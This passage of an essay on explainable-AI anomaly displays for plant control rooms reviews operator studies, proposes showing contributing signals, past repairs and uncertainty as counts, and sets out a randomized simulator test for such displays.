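The warnings made students faster, and over 77 per cent found them helpful, but they did not improve accuracy. Accuracy fell overall, though not by a statistically significant amount. It fell more in the lowest-scoring group, but the researchers formed that group afterwards, so the larger fall may be partly chance. With the warnings, these students clicked less often and a larger share of their clicks were on relevant variables, yet they did not diagnose better. This is a reason for caution about the ring chart, which Boxberg's operators valued for directing attention.

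When a display gives advice, and what the operator must do to get it, may matter as much as the advice itself. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), six of eight participants preferred to have the AI's help from the start when marking brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They counted the awakenings more accurately when they used the AI afterwards to check their own work, but this took about twice as long. In an older study, *Fault management in supervisory control*, 30 maritime students took more wrong actions when a tool gave them the answer directly than when they had to enter the symptoms first, although the advice was the same.

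Ratings and performance also gave different impressions in experiments with a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 people among four combinations of alarms and procedures. The group with paper procedures and colour-coded alarms rated its procedures slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs, including the group with AI support. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes that support as a short procedure with the root cause of a predicted failure. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found that AI support could improve performance and reduce mental workload, but that operators might lose track of the plant as they came to depend on it.

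For most choices about a display, designers still have only preferences to go on.

| Choice | Measured performance | Preference or opinion |
|---|---|---|
| How many signals to show | Directing attention did not improve students' accuracy; no test varied the number | Boxberg's operators and the shopping-mall engineers wanted the relevant signals picked out |
| When to show past repairs | Help was more accurate as a later check in the sleep study, which did not use past repairs | Boxberg's operators wanted them when the logbook recorded the repair |
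| How to mark uncertainty | None | The guidebook recommends it, but some users did not understand the bands |
| How to record the fault | None | Boxberg's operators feared careless and conflicting entries |

A reasonable display would show the few signals that contribute most to an anomaly and state how much of it the remaining signals account for. If the top three of 40 signals account for 85 per cent of the anomaly, the chart suggests where to look for the fault. If they account for only 20 per cent, the operator needs to see that the other 37 share the remaining 80 per cent, or the chart will suggest a location that the data do not support.

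Past repairs could appear on a separate chart after the operator has looked at the current signals. The display should include cases that looked similar but had a different fault. An entry such as "Clogged mill in four of six similar events, failed sensor in two" gives a field operator two things to check. When the plant needs a response within a minute, the display should show the location first and the history later.

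To show uncertainty, the plant could try counts instead of bands, such as "crews found a fault after 14 of the last 20 alerts at this level". An anomaly score alone cannot provide this figure because it is not a probability. The count also shows how little evidence there is, since 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 46 to 88 per cent.

Such counts depend on honest records. Boxberg's operators worried that "chronic dissenters" would reject every alert, training the model to ignore real anomalies, and that several operators would leave contradictory notes about one event. The guidebook suggests expert review and giving more weight to experienced users. A plant could also record the operator's first impression separately from the field crew's finding and retrain the model only on the finding. The crew would record whether the fault was in the machine, the sensor or the model,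 what they repaired, and whether the problem returned.

### How a plant could test a display

Boxberg's operators already train on a simulator, where a plant can introduce faults safely. Each operator would handle half the runs with the existing screens and half with the new display added, in random order. As in the study by Adhitya and colleagues, the first run with each setup would be practice. Some runs would include a false alert, a bad sensor, a chart that points to the wrong equipment, or a fault that the model misses.

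The scoring could follow *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026), which studied faults in generative-AI workflows. The study scored locating a fault separately from choosing a repair, set a time limit and included workflows with no fault. Ten users diagnosed 91.7 per cent of cases correctly with software diagnostics and 55.0 per cent without. The published percentages imply that they recognised all 20 fault-free workflows with the diagnostics and 19 of 20 without, so they did not improve simply by reporting more faults.

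A measure of how long operators take to find the correct fault has to include the runs in which they never find it. Suppose operators have 15 minutes per run. With one display they find four of ten faults, taking 3 minutes each, and with another they find nine of ten, taking 5 minutes each. Averaging only the solved runs makes the first display look faster. Counting each unsolved run as 15 minutes gives averages of 10.2 minutes for the first display and 6 minutes for the second.

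Wrong repairs are first actions that would not fix the fault, including any work on a healthy machine after a false alert. Missed faults are those the operator has not reported by the time limit. The researchers should count missed faults separately for runs with and without an alert, because an operator who relies on the dashboard may stop watching for anything it does not flag. They could also pause some runs and ask the operator what the plant is doing, to check for the loss of awareness that Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn about.

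If 24 operators each completed eight faulty runs, the plant would have 96 runs for each display. That would probably be enough to detect a rise in correct diagnoses from 60 to 80 per cent, which takes about 80 independent runs per display. Detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent would take more than 350 per display, so several plants would have to pool their results. If operators found flagged faults sooner with the dashboard but missed more of the unflagged ones, the plant could show the dashboard only after an alert, as the Boxberg operators suggested.
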